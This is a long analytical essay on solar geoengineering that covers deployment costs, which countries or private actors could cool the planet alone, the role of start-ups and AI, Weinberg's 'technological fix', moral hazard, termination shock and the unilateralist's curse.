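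Other estimates are higher. ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit*, an article on the financial risks of geoengineering, suggests a full-scale programme would cost perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion a year. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) puts the cost of a large deployment at tens of billions of dollars.

| Estimate | Direct cost per year | What the money buys |
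|---|---|---|
| Physics World, on Smith and Wagner | $2–2.5 billion, averaged over 15 years | Half of the increase in radiative forcing |
| ECGI | Perhaps $10–20 billion | Substantial cooling at full scale |
| Horton and colleagues | Tens of billions | A planet 1 °C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be |

Smith worked on both the lowest and the highest of these estimates, so the gap between them probably comes more from how much cooling each programme would deliver, and how fast, than from disagreement about engineering. A programme that starts small and adds aircraft every year also has a low average cost in its first 15 years.

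All three figures could be too low if the particles are solid. The Debrief reports that solid particles might need ten times as many flights as modelled, which could raise costs about tenfold. That would match Halstead's suspicion, but only for materials other than sulphur.

Direct costs also leave out the harm to everyone else. In *The social costs of solar radiation management*, Bronsther and Xu (2025) estimate the side effects at between $0 and $809 billion a year. The top of that range is about forty times ECGI's higher figure. The range is too wide to show whether geoengineering is worth doing. But a lone deployer would bear only its own share of any harm, as Wagner and Weitzman pointed out, and the other countries harmed would have a reason to stop it.

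Many governments could pay the direct cost. Wagner's book *Geoengineering* counts around 35 countries with military budgets of at least $5 billion, 24 of them above $10 billion, and concludes that deployment is within reach of dozens of them. Far fewer could afford it if it cost tens of billions a year. Horton and colleagues think the largest companies and richest individuals might also be able to afford the annual bill. But $20 billion a year for 25 years comes to $500 billion, so an individual acting alone (a "Greenfinger") would need one of the largest fortunes in history and would have to be willing to spend all of it.

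### Ten countries, five or two

*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), published in November by Harvard University's climate institute, the Salata Institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Horton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by asking whether each possible deployer could build and fly the aircraft, and whether it could continue if powerful countries objected.

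Horton and colleagues chose an extreme scenario, in which one actor makes the planet 1 °C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise have been. The planet would cool by about 0.5 °C per decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming. They do not consider this sensible, but note that some influential commentators are contemplating something close to it. The deployer would have to inject between one and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year over the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. That would take from just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft, and no existing aircraft can carry such heavy loads so high.

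Only a few countries have companies that could design and build one. The table combines Horton and colleagues' lists of leading manufacturers with their assessment of which countries have access to suitable airbases.

| Country | Makes airframes | Makes engines | Has suitable airbases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now |
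| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Canada | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes | No |

Horton and colleagues count all ten as technically capable because they consider the three without airbases rich and influential enough to obtain them. When Horton announced the paper to a mailing list (Horton 2025, *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering*), the climate researcher Douglas MacMartin asked in the same thread why it included countries that do not make aircraft engines. The question matters because only five of the ten appear on both lists of manufacturers. The other five would have to buy engines or airframes from abroad, and a supplier's government could block the sale.

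The same analysis suggests that a Greenfinger, a billionaire trying to cool the planet alone, could be unable to buy the aircraft at any price. Aerospace companies depend so heavily on their governments for contracts and support that, according to Horton and colleagues, they would almost certainly not build such a fleet without at least tacit government approval.

The second requirement is enough power to go ahead against strong opposition and withstand whatever other countries do in response. Horton and colleagues think that only the United States and China have it. In 2023 the United States spent about $916 billion on defence, China about $269 billion, and Russia, the third-largest spender, $109 billion. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy was about two and a half times the size of India's, the world's third largest.

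They use India to illustrate the problem. If India tried to cool the planet while both superpowers objected, China could stop exporting the ingredients India's drug industry depends on and press Russia to withhold spare parts from the Indian military. Either superpower could attack India's digital infrastructure.

Weitzman predicted that the level of cooling would be the highest that any country wants. If Horton and colleagues are right, that prediction needs a large amendment, because most countries could act alone only if both the United States and China allowed it. If both objected, there would probably be no large deployment, however badly India or a small island state wanted one. If only one objected, Horton and colleagues think nobody can know in advance who would prevail. If neither cared much, other capable countries would have more freedom to act.

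### How well the Cold War supports the argument

Horton and colleagues test their reasoning on three disputes from the Cold War, the last period with two superpowers. In the first, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted scientific research in Antarctica, and the research went ahead after three countries with territorial claims dropped their objections.

The second dispute supports the argument less well than they suggest. In 1963 the superpowers and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but France and China refused to join. France announced its switch to underground tests only in 1974, after protests and lawsuits, and China stopped atmospheric testing in 1980. Secret American assistance made the French switch possible and probably helped China too. Superpower opposition therefore took 11 years to work on France and 17 to work on China, and it worked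 partly through help rather than punishment. In 11 years, a deployer that kept to Horton and colleagues' schedule would cool the planet by more than half a degree.

The superpowers did not use every means they had to stop France and China from becoming nuclear powers. They might similarly be able to stop a determined middle power from cooling the planet but be unwilling to accept the consequences.

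The third case is the closest to geoengineering. In Project West Ford, the US Air Force planned to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit, forming a belt that would reflect military radio signals around the world. Astronomers objected, and in 1962 the Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt by launching needles in the opposite direction. This was a threat to use a countermeasure, like those that Parker and colleagues analyse, but the United States evidently did not believe it and completed the experiment in May 1963.

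Horton and colleagues' conclusion is also limited by their scenario, which excludes deployments that build up over several decades and those confined to the polar regions. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Update*, by Schiff, cites a 2025 finding by Duffey and colleagues that existing aircraft could inject particles at low altitude near the poles. An actor satisfied with the cooling this produces could avoid the hardest technical requirement, which is developing new aircraft. A tropical programme would still need them, but if cooling is roughly proportional to the sulphur injected, one that aimed for 0.1 °C would need only about a tenth of the fleet. A small programme might also face less opposition. Horton and colleagues therefore make a strong case that few actors could quickly cool the whole planet by a degree, but a much weaker case that few could begin a more limited programme.

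### Balloons and start-ups

The actor closest to Victor's Greenfinger is Make Sunsets, an American start-up that releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Its co-founder Luke Iseman, a former director of hardware at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, says in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that nobody asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change, and that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it." The company was still selling credits in February, according to Chalmin's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (2026), an update for a group that campaigns against geoengineering.

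Thousands of activists working together might be able to cool the planet, though one start-up cannot. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider a campaign by private groups to launch large numbers of small balloons. They judge it technically possible and think that states would find it hard to control. MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare* reports that hobby kits for high-altitude balloons cost as little as $25 and that each balloon might carry a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide. The balloon would burst above 20 kilometres and release the gas.

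Balloons would be a poor way to cool the planet by a degree. Even the low end of Horton and colleagues' range, one million tonnes of sulphur a year, would require two million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, because half of the compound's weight is oxygen. If each balloon carried 5 kilograms, activists would have to launch 400 million a year, more than a million a day. At $25 each, the kits alone would cost $10 billion a year, so balloons would be no cheaper than aircraft. A balloon campaign could still cause diplomatic trouble long before it measurably affected the climate.

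Stardust, a start-up with laboratories in Israel, has much more money and is developing its own reflective particle as an alternative to sulphate. Chalmin reports that it raised $60 million in one funding round. *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* (Geoengineering News, 2026) puts its total funding at $75 million and mentions plans for airborne experiments in April 2026. That is a lot for research, but less than 1 percent of the cost of one year of deployment, assuming that cost is $10 billion.

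Stardust presents itself as a supplier to governments. Temple writes in *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet* that the company may be willing to wait until governments are ready to deploy its system, but its investors may be less patient. Wagner told Temple that financial pressure could "drive the timelines". In May 2026 three of Stardust's staff and Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, published a paper on the technical side of coordinating a deployment among several states. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as an interim measure.

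A paper about coordination does not oblige Stardust to wait for coordination. The supplier model also carries a risk, because a company that sold a finished particle and a way to deliver it could help a government that lacked the expertise to develop its own. Horton and colleagues' list of capable countries would then be too short, unless the company's home government blocked the sale. Horton and colleagues consider solid particles much more scientifically uncertain than sulphur, so if Stardust's particle is solid, the company would first have to succeed at research that a sulphur programme could skip.

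### Money and rivalry

Stardust is part of a larger rise in private funding for solar geoengineering. Overall funding for the field grew more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025, mostly from private funders with links to the technology industry, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026). The foundation is critical of the field, but supporters of the research describe the same growth.

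In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for the three-day Global Risk and Stabilization Summit. Renaissance Philanthropy, a two-year-old American non-profit, ran the summit through its programme on climate emergencies. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field growing more willing to appear in public but deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for geoengineering research.

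DSG, an organisation that works on the governance of solar geoengineering, co-hosted a session there. In DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, two of its leaders write that some participants pushed to speed up the field with fewer constraints, and that people from the global South and from communities vulnerable to climate change made up a small share of those present. The people who decide what to research now will influence which kinds of deployment become possible later, although none of this amounts to a plan for one actor to deploy.

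Governments have also shown more interest, some of it for reasons that have little to do with climate. In *Planetary Power*, a collection of six articles from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lazard (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly appear to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. The collection's introduction more cautiously describes their strategies as still unformed but changing quickly. Kelkar (2026) likewise writes in *Weather sovereignty* that the United States and China have begun to treat atmospheric intervention as a national security issue.

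For example, *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026) describes a report from the American Council for Capital Formation, led by a former climate adviser to President Trump. The report calls for international governance to make unilateral deployment less likely, but it also urges the United States to lead research in case China advances first. A Chinese official could make the same argument for a Chinese programme, and the two countries would then be building the capability out of fear of each other.

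The desire for prestige could also lead a country to cool the planet more. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, argues that a conspicuous deployment could signal a country's power, which makes bigger deployments more likely. In Weitzman's terms, a government that wanted status would have a higher ideal level of cooling than its climate alone would justify. If only two countries can act against opposition, and they are rivals, this motive is more worrying than it would be in a small country.

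### Which constraints AI could loosen

A lone deployer would need materials, aircraft and a way to monitor the results. It would also have to continue deployment for decades and withstand retaliation. Any claim about how AI could help with each of these is an inference.

Sulphur is cheap and available worldwide, so materials would hardly constrain a sulphur programme. AI could help more with solid particles, because researchers still have to find a substance that reflects sunlight well, doesn't clump in the air and does little harm. Computers can screen many candidates, but someone would still have to test the best ones in the stratosphere.

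AI could also shorten the time needed to design an aircraft and its engines, which would help countries such as India and Brazil that build airframes but not suitable engines. It would do less to speed up factory construction and flight tests. Most of the cost recurs every year because the fleet has to keep flying, so a cheaper design would save little over the life of the programme. Autonomous aircraft would reduce the need for pilots, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse to take part.

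Better climate models would help a deployer predict the effects of its particles. According to *Planetary Power*, models give conflicting predictions about whether geoengineering would bring some regions more rain or less. AI might reduce the part of this uncertainty that comes from flaws in the models, but no model can remove the rest, which comes from chaotic variation in the climate. Other countries could also use AI to gather evidence that a programme had harmed them or to detect a secret one, though a fleet of a hundred large aircraft would be hard to hide anyway.

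Sustaining the cooling is harder still. *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026), from the University of Chicago's climate engineering initiative (CSEi), explains that the particles fall out of the stratosphere within about two years, so spraying has to continue for as long as the warming it offsets. AI could run much of the operation with few staff, but the next government could still stop funding it.

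AI might change the danger of retaliation most, and could either increase or reduce it. Horton and colleagues assume that the United States and China will remain the only superpowers until at least 2050. A country that used AI to gain a large economic and military lead could ignore threats that would stop it today. The same two countries currently lead in AI, so it seems more likely to widen their advantage over everyone else than to create a third power. A company with the best AI would still need its government's permission, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and a private fleet of aircraft would be easier to stop than software.

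## What technological fixes solve and what they leave unsolved

Even a country that could cool the planet on its own might solve less of the climate problem than it hoped. The debate about how far technology can solve social problems goes back to the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and coined the term "technological fix" in 1965.

### Weinberg's argument

In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems exist because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, and that solving one means persuading each of them to give up something now for a benefit that seems remote. He called this social engineering, which included laws, education and moral appeals. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. President Kennedy, for example, decided almost single-handedly to send people to the Moon. Weinberg therefore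 wanted to find technologies that would get around social problems, or at least make them easier to solve, without requiring people to become less greedy or lazy.

Weinberg's examples included the intrauterine device (IUD), which requires a woman to decide once, whereas the pill works only if she stays motivated every day. He also cited the hydrogen bomb, which discouraged large wars because a leader who started one would probably die in it. To relieve water shortages, he proposed using giant nuclear reactors to desalinate seawater, so that nobody would have to give up a green lawn or take water from a neighbour. He expected the first large plant to produce water for about 22 cents per thousand gallons, at a time when Los Angeles paid 20 to 25 cents.

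These examples require very different numbers of decisions. Millions of women have to accept an IUD, but a few governments can build hydrogen bombs. One government can start solar geoengineering, but somebody then has to choose to continue it every year, which makes it more like the pill than the IUD.

Weinberg thought that technology could buy time for slower social change, but he did not think it could replace social engineering. He conceded that fixes were at best temporary and created new problems as they solved old ones. The peace that the hydrogen bomb had brought was "metastable", meaning that a disturbance could end it.

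### Air conditioners for Watts

In August 1965, harsh police treatment of a Black motorist led to a week of riots in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Two days after the riots ended, Alvin Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, and suggested that the government air-condition slum dwellings. Four days later he sent the idea to the head of California's investigation into the riots, estimating a cost of $40 million for about 150,000 dwellings. Johnston (2018) found the letters and describes them in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, but no replies survive.

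Weinberg admitted to a colleague that the idea of putting air conditioning in low-income housing was "superficial and possibly heartless," but he thought it might work. He listed it among his fanciful examples in the 1966 lecture, yet later lobbied the Johnson administration to do it.

Hot weather may well make riots more likely, but with cooler homes the residents of Watts would still have faced the same police and poverty. Weinberg knew this, and told the science adviser that he wanted to prevent riots only long enough for deeper changes to take effect. His plan therefore depended on governments making those changes in the meantime, even though fewer riots would have given them one less reason to hurry.

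### Symptoms and side effects

Treating symptoms is not always a fault in a technological fix, though critics often object to it. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) retells a favorite streetcar story of Howard Scott, who led a movement of engineers between the world wars. Passengers kept falling off the outside platforms of crowded cars, and neither laws nor public education stopped them. Engineers then built cars without platforms, which prevented these injuries even though passengers were as careless as before.

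Vaccines are an even better example. A polio vaccine protects a child whatever happens to the rest of society. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, who called Weinberg's ideas simplistic, accepted polio vaccines and safer cars as sensible fixes, but they doubted that poverty was nearly as easy to fix, because it depends on how people live in relation to each other.

A fix that leaves the cause in place can be good enough if it prevents most of the harm. Solar geoengineering would leave some of the harm because the oceans would keep getting more acidic.

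Fixes can also cause new harm. Weinberg himself acknowledged that new farming methods in India had put farm laborers out of work and disrupted village life. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* describes nanoparticle water filters that could give poor communities clean water but release toxic particles when thrown away.

Weinberg replied that social reforms also have side effects, and that they go wrong more often because they try to deal with the heart of a problem. He gave Marxism as an example. This is a good answer to comparisons of a flawed technology with a perfect reform, but a few examples cannot establish which kind of remedy is safer on average. Many technologies also need social reforms to work. Richard Meier, a chemist who had promoted technical solutions to social problems before Weinberg did, criticised Weinberg's plan for huge nuclear-powered farming and industrial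 complexes. Meier said similar projects had failed because their planners neglected laws, customs, education and management.

### Values in a technical choice

People who propose a fix may treat a dispute about values as a technical question. The philosopher Arne Naess argued that a fix often looks reasonable only because its supporters have defined the problem narrowly. Weinberg, for example, saw the IUD as a way to reduce the motivation that birth control required, but Johnston points out that it also shifted power from the women who used it to medical experts. A method that women cannot easily stop using is an advantage if the problem is population growth, but it may be a drawback if the problem is that women have too little control over their own lives.

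The opponents of a fix have values too. Weinberg asked what right water experts had to insist that Americans give up swimming pools if engineers could supply more water. According to the University of Colorado's *FAQ to Accompany Pielke (2009) on Air Capture*, some people oppose air capture, the use of machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, because it would weaken their ability to use climate policy for other purposes. At its best, a fix ends a dispute by giving each side what it wants, as desalination could where people compete for water from the same river.

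Solar geoengineering cannot give every country the amount of cooling it wants, because countries want different amounts and all share one climate. Brookings notes that buyers can usually reject a product they dislike, which pushes companies to improve it, but that a few people generally control the development of a technological fix. When one actor imposes the fix on everybody, there are no buyers whose rejection would push that actor to improve it.

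### Three rules for choosing a fix

In 2008 the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for identifying problems that research can help to solve fairly soon. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains that they developed the rules by comparing vaccination with teaching children to read. In plain terms, the rules are:

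1. The technology itself should do most of what is needed to solve the problem.
2. People should be able to judge whether it works by clear and largely uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standard technique that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three conditions. A vaccine works reliably even in a badly organised health system, its benefits are hard to dispute, and researchers have had more than two centuries to improve on the first vaccine. How well children learn to read depends much more on the people and institutions involved, and no teaching method has won lasting acceptance.

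Sarewitz and Nelson also applied their rules to climate change and, according to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, recommended more research on air capture instead of low-carbon energy. As Pease (2009) pointed out in *How Might We Cool The Earth?*, air capture also has the political advantage of not needing the cooperation of people who own coal-fired power stations. AI might make air capture cheaper by finding better materials for absorbing carbon dioxide. The table applies the rules to air capture, vaccination and solar geoengineering.

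| Rule | Vaccination | Solar geoengineering | Cheap air capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology does most of the work | Yes | For average temperature, but not for ocean acidity | Yes, if people build enough of it |
| People can agree on whether it works | Mostly | For average temperature, but not for a particular drought or storm | Yes, by measuring the carbon dioxide removed |
| A standard technique already exists | Yes | No | Only on a very small scale |

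The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. judges geoengineering more harshly, arguing in the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Why I Support a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering Technologies* that it fails all three rules. His best argument concerns the second rule. If a severe cold wave hit the United States soon after deployment began, some people would blame the particles and others ordinary variation, and scientists probably could not settle the matter. When governments tried to modify the weather in the last century, the public held them responsible for bad weather whether or not they had caused it.

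On the third rule, Pielke describes a paradox in which researchers cannot learn how geoengineering works on a whole planet without trying it, but their ignorance is a reason not to try. But his verdict on the first rule is too strong. The Pinatubo eruption showed that particles in the stratosphere lower the average temperature, although it could not show what decades of injections would do to rainfall.

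In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz find that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no established theory or standard technique to build on. The paper recommends using the rules to screen out unpromising options.

The price of air capture, rather than the rules, determines who could pay for it. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so removing one year's emissions would cost $4 trillion at $100 a tonne and $400 billion at $10 a tonne. The second figure is less than half of what the United States spent on defence in 2023. One country could therefore fund air capture on this scale alone only if the price fell very far, whereas solar geoengineering is already cheap enough for several countries to do alone.

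### Whether a fix weakens other efforts

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when something protects us from the consequences. In climate policy, the worry is that the prospect of geoengineering will lead people to cut emissions less. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* prefers the term "crowding out", considers the effect real, and predicts that vested interests will use geoengineering as another excuse for inaction.

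Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, tested the effect with 120 students at Appalachian State University. The students played 15 rounds online in groups of three, which the researchers reshuffled after every round. In each round, a player had 100 tokens and could invest them in emissions cuts that reduced everyone's losses from climate change. Groups did best when all three players invested everything, but a purely selfish player would have invested nothing.

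From the sixth round, 57 of the students could also use geoengineering. After seeing how much their group had cut, each student chose a level of geoengineering at no cost, and the highest choice applied to the whole group. Students differed in how much they wanted. Geoengineering could prevent only part of the losses, and larger cuts reduced the need for it.

| Average tokens invested in emissions cuts | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–15 |
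|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering never available | 47.7 | 32.6 |
| Geoengineering available from round 6 | 48.1 | 41.0 |

Cooperation declined in both groups, as it usually does in games like this. But the students who could use geoengineering invested about 26 percent more in the later rounds than those who could not, the opposite of what moral hazard would produce. The anti-driver incentive, which is to cut emissions so that a free driver wants less cooling, may explain this. The average level of geoengineering was 25 percent above the best level, and the player who wanted the most set the level in about 80 percent of cases.

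The result is less reassuring outside the laboratory because every player knew exactly how well geoengineering would work, cuts took effect at once, and nobody had a financial stake in coal or faced an election. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* cites a conflicting result from a 2022 study by Andrews, Delton and Kline, in which anticipating moral hazard undermined emissions cuts in a geoengineering game.

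Hearing about geoengineering seems to change public support for cutting emissions little in either direction. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Christine Merk and Gernot Wagner showed about 340,000 people on Facebook either posts about geoengineering or ordinary posts about cutting emissions, then measured support for a large American environmental group. They counted "likes" and newsletter sign-ups, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024). Some posts described geoengineering as part of a sensible mix of policies, and others as an excuse invented by oil companies. Most versions made little difference, although extreme messages and messengers sometimes did. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* likewise reports no loss of support for emissions cuts when people read a neutral account of geoengineering that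 included the risks.

But public opinion may not decide how much a country emits, as Corry (2025) objected in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, a mailing-list discussion of a similar survey experiment. Giving a "like" takes no effort, and a company that wants to delay regulation does not need to change the average voter's mind. Since 1992, climate policy has relied on one promised technology after another, including carbon capture and, later, ways of removing carbon from the air. The concentration of carbon dioxide rose from 363 parts per million (ppm) in 1997 to 386 in 2009, according to Pease, and has since reached about 427. The promises may have encouraged delay, but governments that did not want to cut emissions might have delayed anyway.

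Jasanoff (2021), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech*, contrasts American subsidies for vaccine makers with decades of underinvestment in nursing homes and care for the elderly. This underinvestment counts against preferring technical solutions if that preference caused it. However, most of it came before the COVID-19 vaccines, so the subsidies for those vaccines cannot have caused it.

Investors and governments could also respond to geoengineering before anyone uses it. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) models an economy in which both expect it to arrive. In the model's central estimates, this expectation raises the present value of fossil-fuel companies by 6.5 percent and lowers the best carbon tax by about 3.4 percent. These figures come from the model, not from market data. The lower tax makes sense if the cooling lasts, because each tonne of carbon dioxide then does less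 harm, but it is a mistake if the cooling fails.

### Termination shock

If a deployer stopped adding particles, the warming they had masked would return quickly, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries after the particles have gone. Climate scientists call this rapid warming termination shock.

Hartzmark and Shue call the hidden warming "ecological debt". In their model, warming without geoengineering depends on the concentration of carbon dioxide *S*, measured in ppm:

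warming = 2.3 × log₂(*S*/280)

The formula adds 2.3 °C of warming for each doubling of the CO₂ concentration from its pre-industrial level of 280 ppm. At today's 427 ppm, it gives 1.4 °C. At 706 ppm, it gives about 3.1 °C. If a country held warming at 1.5 °C while the concentration rose to that level, the debt of suppressed warming would be 1.6 °C, or more than 60 years of warming at the current rate.

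The rest of the world would depend on the deployer to keep going. A war, an economic collapse or a change of government could interrupt the programme. The deployer could also threaten to stop unless other countries paid it, although it would suffer from the warming too. Another country with suitable aircraft could take over before most of the particles had fallen. But Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China can act against opposition, and if they are right, this possibility is much less reassuring. Having few capable actors makes free driving less likely, but it also leaves fewer countries able to take over if the deployer stops.

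Some fixes do not create this dependence. Once countries had eradicated smallpox, they could stop vaccinating against it. Geoengineering can end safely only if somebody reduces the carbon dioxide in the meantime or phases out the cooling very gradually.

Hartzmark and Shue nevertheless find that the option of geoengineering makes the world better off on their central estimates. They assume a 0.5 percent chance each year that geoengineering ends suddenly, or about 22 percent over 50 years and 39 percent over a century. They also assume that nobody can restart it and that the shock permanently reduces productivity, by 12.5 percent if the concentration has reached 800 ppm. The option is still beneficial because geoengineering prevents decades of damage before the debt becomes large, and because a technological breakthrough often arrives before anyone needs to deploy it. The result reverses if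 sudden termination is very likely and does great harm even at moderate concentrations.

In the model, the danger of termination eventually strengthens the case for dealing with the cause of warming. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming that would follow termination, so at high concentrations the best carbon tax is higher with geoengineering than without it. But once geoengineering begins, research on carbon removal stays below the level it would otherwise have reached until the concentration rises to 706 ppm. Weinberg hoped that fixes would give people time to deal with causes, but before that point geoengineering also reduces the incentive to use the time.

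### Superintelligence and the will to cut emissions

In 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed "fixing the climate" among the achievements he expected from AI. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, objects that people who make such claims seldom explain how greater intelligence would produce the result.

Alex Friedman (2026), a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, argues in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* that people lack the willpower to stop climate change, not the information. He imagines them spending $15 trillion to build a superintelligence by 2035 and asking it how to stop climate change. It tells them to invest more than $6 trillion a year in measures they have known about since the early 2020s. Meanwhile, the data centres built for it have increased fossil fuel use. Friedman would rather see the United States introduce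 a carbon tax, as Singapore has done, and modernise its electricity grid, as China has.

Friedman is right that governments already know how to cut emissions. But besides giving advice, an AI might invent something that makes the cuts cheaper. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the case for this approach. If clean energy cost less than fossil fuels, every country would want it, and governments would have no burden to divide among themselves.

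In the earlier two-country example, a cut cost 3 units and brought each country a benefit of 2, so neither country made it. If a new technology reduced the cost to 1.5, each country would gain 0.5 by cutting even if the other did nothing, so neither would need unusual willpower. Each could still refuse to cut, whereas neither could refuse the other's geoengineering. Real countries receive a much smaller share of the total benefit, so most would need clean energy to be almost as cheap as fossil fuel, or cheaper, to gain by cutting alone. Friedman's own examples partly support this reply, because China's rapid construction of wind and solar power depended on cheap equipment as well as political decisions.

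Friedman's stronger argument is about timing. He warns that even nuclear fusion could come too late if the loss of ice sheets and forests had become self-sustaining. His date of 2035 for superintelligence seems late compared with the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, but even if fusion were invented earlier, people would still have to build new power stations and close old ones.

Clean energy also leaves the existing carbon dioxide in the air. Hartzmark and Shue model breakthroughs in both fusion and carbon removal, and find that even a breakthrough in carbon removal does not guarantee that geoengineering can end safely. At their conversion rate of 7.81 billion tonnes per ppm, reducing the concentration from 560 ppm to today's 427 would mean removing about 1,040 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 26 years of current emissions. The machines would also have to remove whatever people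 emitted in the meantime, and cheap removal encourages people to emit more by lowering the carbon price. Governments would still have to keep emissions below the amount the machines could remove, which would take some of the will that Friedman thinks is missing.

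## Why independent actors with good intentions act too often

The free driver in Weitzman's model sets the temperature because it wants more cooling than anyone else. But actors who all want the same thing can also do too much, because they may disagree about what an act will achieve. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step on its own judgement, somebody takes it more often than is good for the group.

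An earlier version of the article, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), imagines twenty countries that could each cool the planet with sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the costs would exceed the benefits. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost 1 °C. The twentieth country would have held back if its forecast had matched the others', whereas a free driver would have gone ahead even if everyone had agreed about the effects.

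### The most optimistic actor decides

Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. If several companies bid for an oil field and each estimates the field's value with some error, the highest bidder is probably one that overestimated it, even if the average bid is about right.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, *N* actors each consider the same act, which has a true value *V* for the common good. Nobody knows *V*. Each actor's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and each acts if its own estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one actor's estimate is positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

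1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the act is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the actors' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. The table shows how often at least one actor goes ahead, both for this act and for a beneficial act with a true value of +1.

| Number of actors | Harmful act (−1) happens | Beneficial act (+1) happens |
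|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 5 | 58% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 97% | Almost 100% |

None of these actors is selfish or biased towards acting. Their estimates are right on average, but the highest estimate alone determines whether anyone acts. The last column shows the benefit of unilateral action. A single actor misses a good opportunity 16 percent of the time, whereas a group of five almost never does.

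The twenty-country example assumes that any of the twenty could go ahead despite opposition. If Horton and colleagues are right that only the United States and China could cool the whole planet quickly against other powers' wishes, the relevant figure for that kind of programme is 29 percent instead of 97.

The unilateralist's curse mostly affects acts whose value is close to zero. If the errors in actors' estimates have a standard deviation of 1, at least one of five actors would carry out an act with a value of −0.1 about 95 percent of the time. An act with a value of −3 would happen less than 1 percent of the time, because somebody would have to misjudge it badly. This is reassuring only if estimates are reasonably accurate. If the standard deviation were 3, the act with a value of −3 would happen 58 percent of the time.

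Even when acts can be undone, Bostrom and colleagues warn that actors who disagree can waste resources by working against each other. The students in Bologna and Wyoming competed in this way when they could cancel each other's geoengineering, although they disagreed about the aim, not the facts.

The reverse problem occurs when any one actor can block an act. If five actors must all approve a beneficial act with a value of +1, it happens only 42 percent of the time, because the most pessimistic one decides. A treaty that every signatory must ratify can fail this way.

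### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group is no longer expected to act too often. They apply the principle equally to blocking and describe three ways to follow it.

One remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. Five actors who averaged their estimates would carry out the harmful act only about 1 percent of the time. But people can hear the same arguments and still disagree, and the actors may not know that the others exist. If the act is releasing dangerous information, sharing the evidence can also spread that information.

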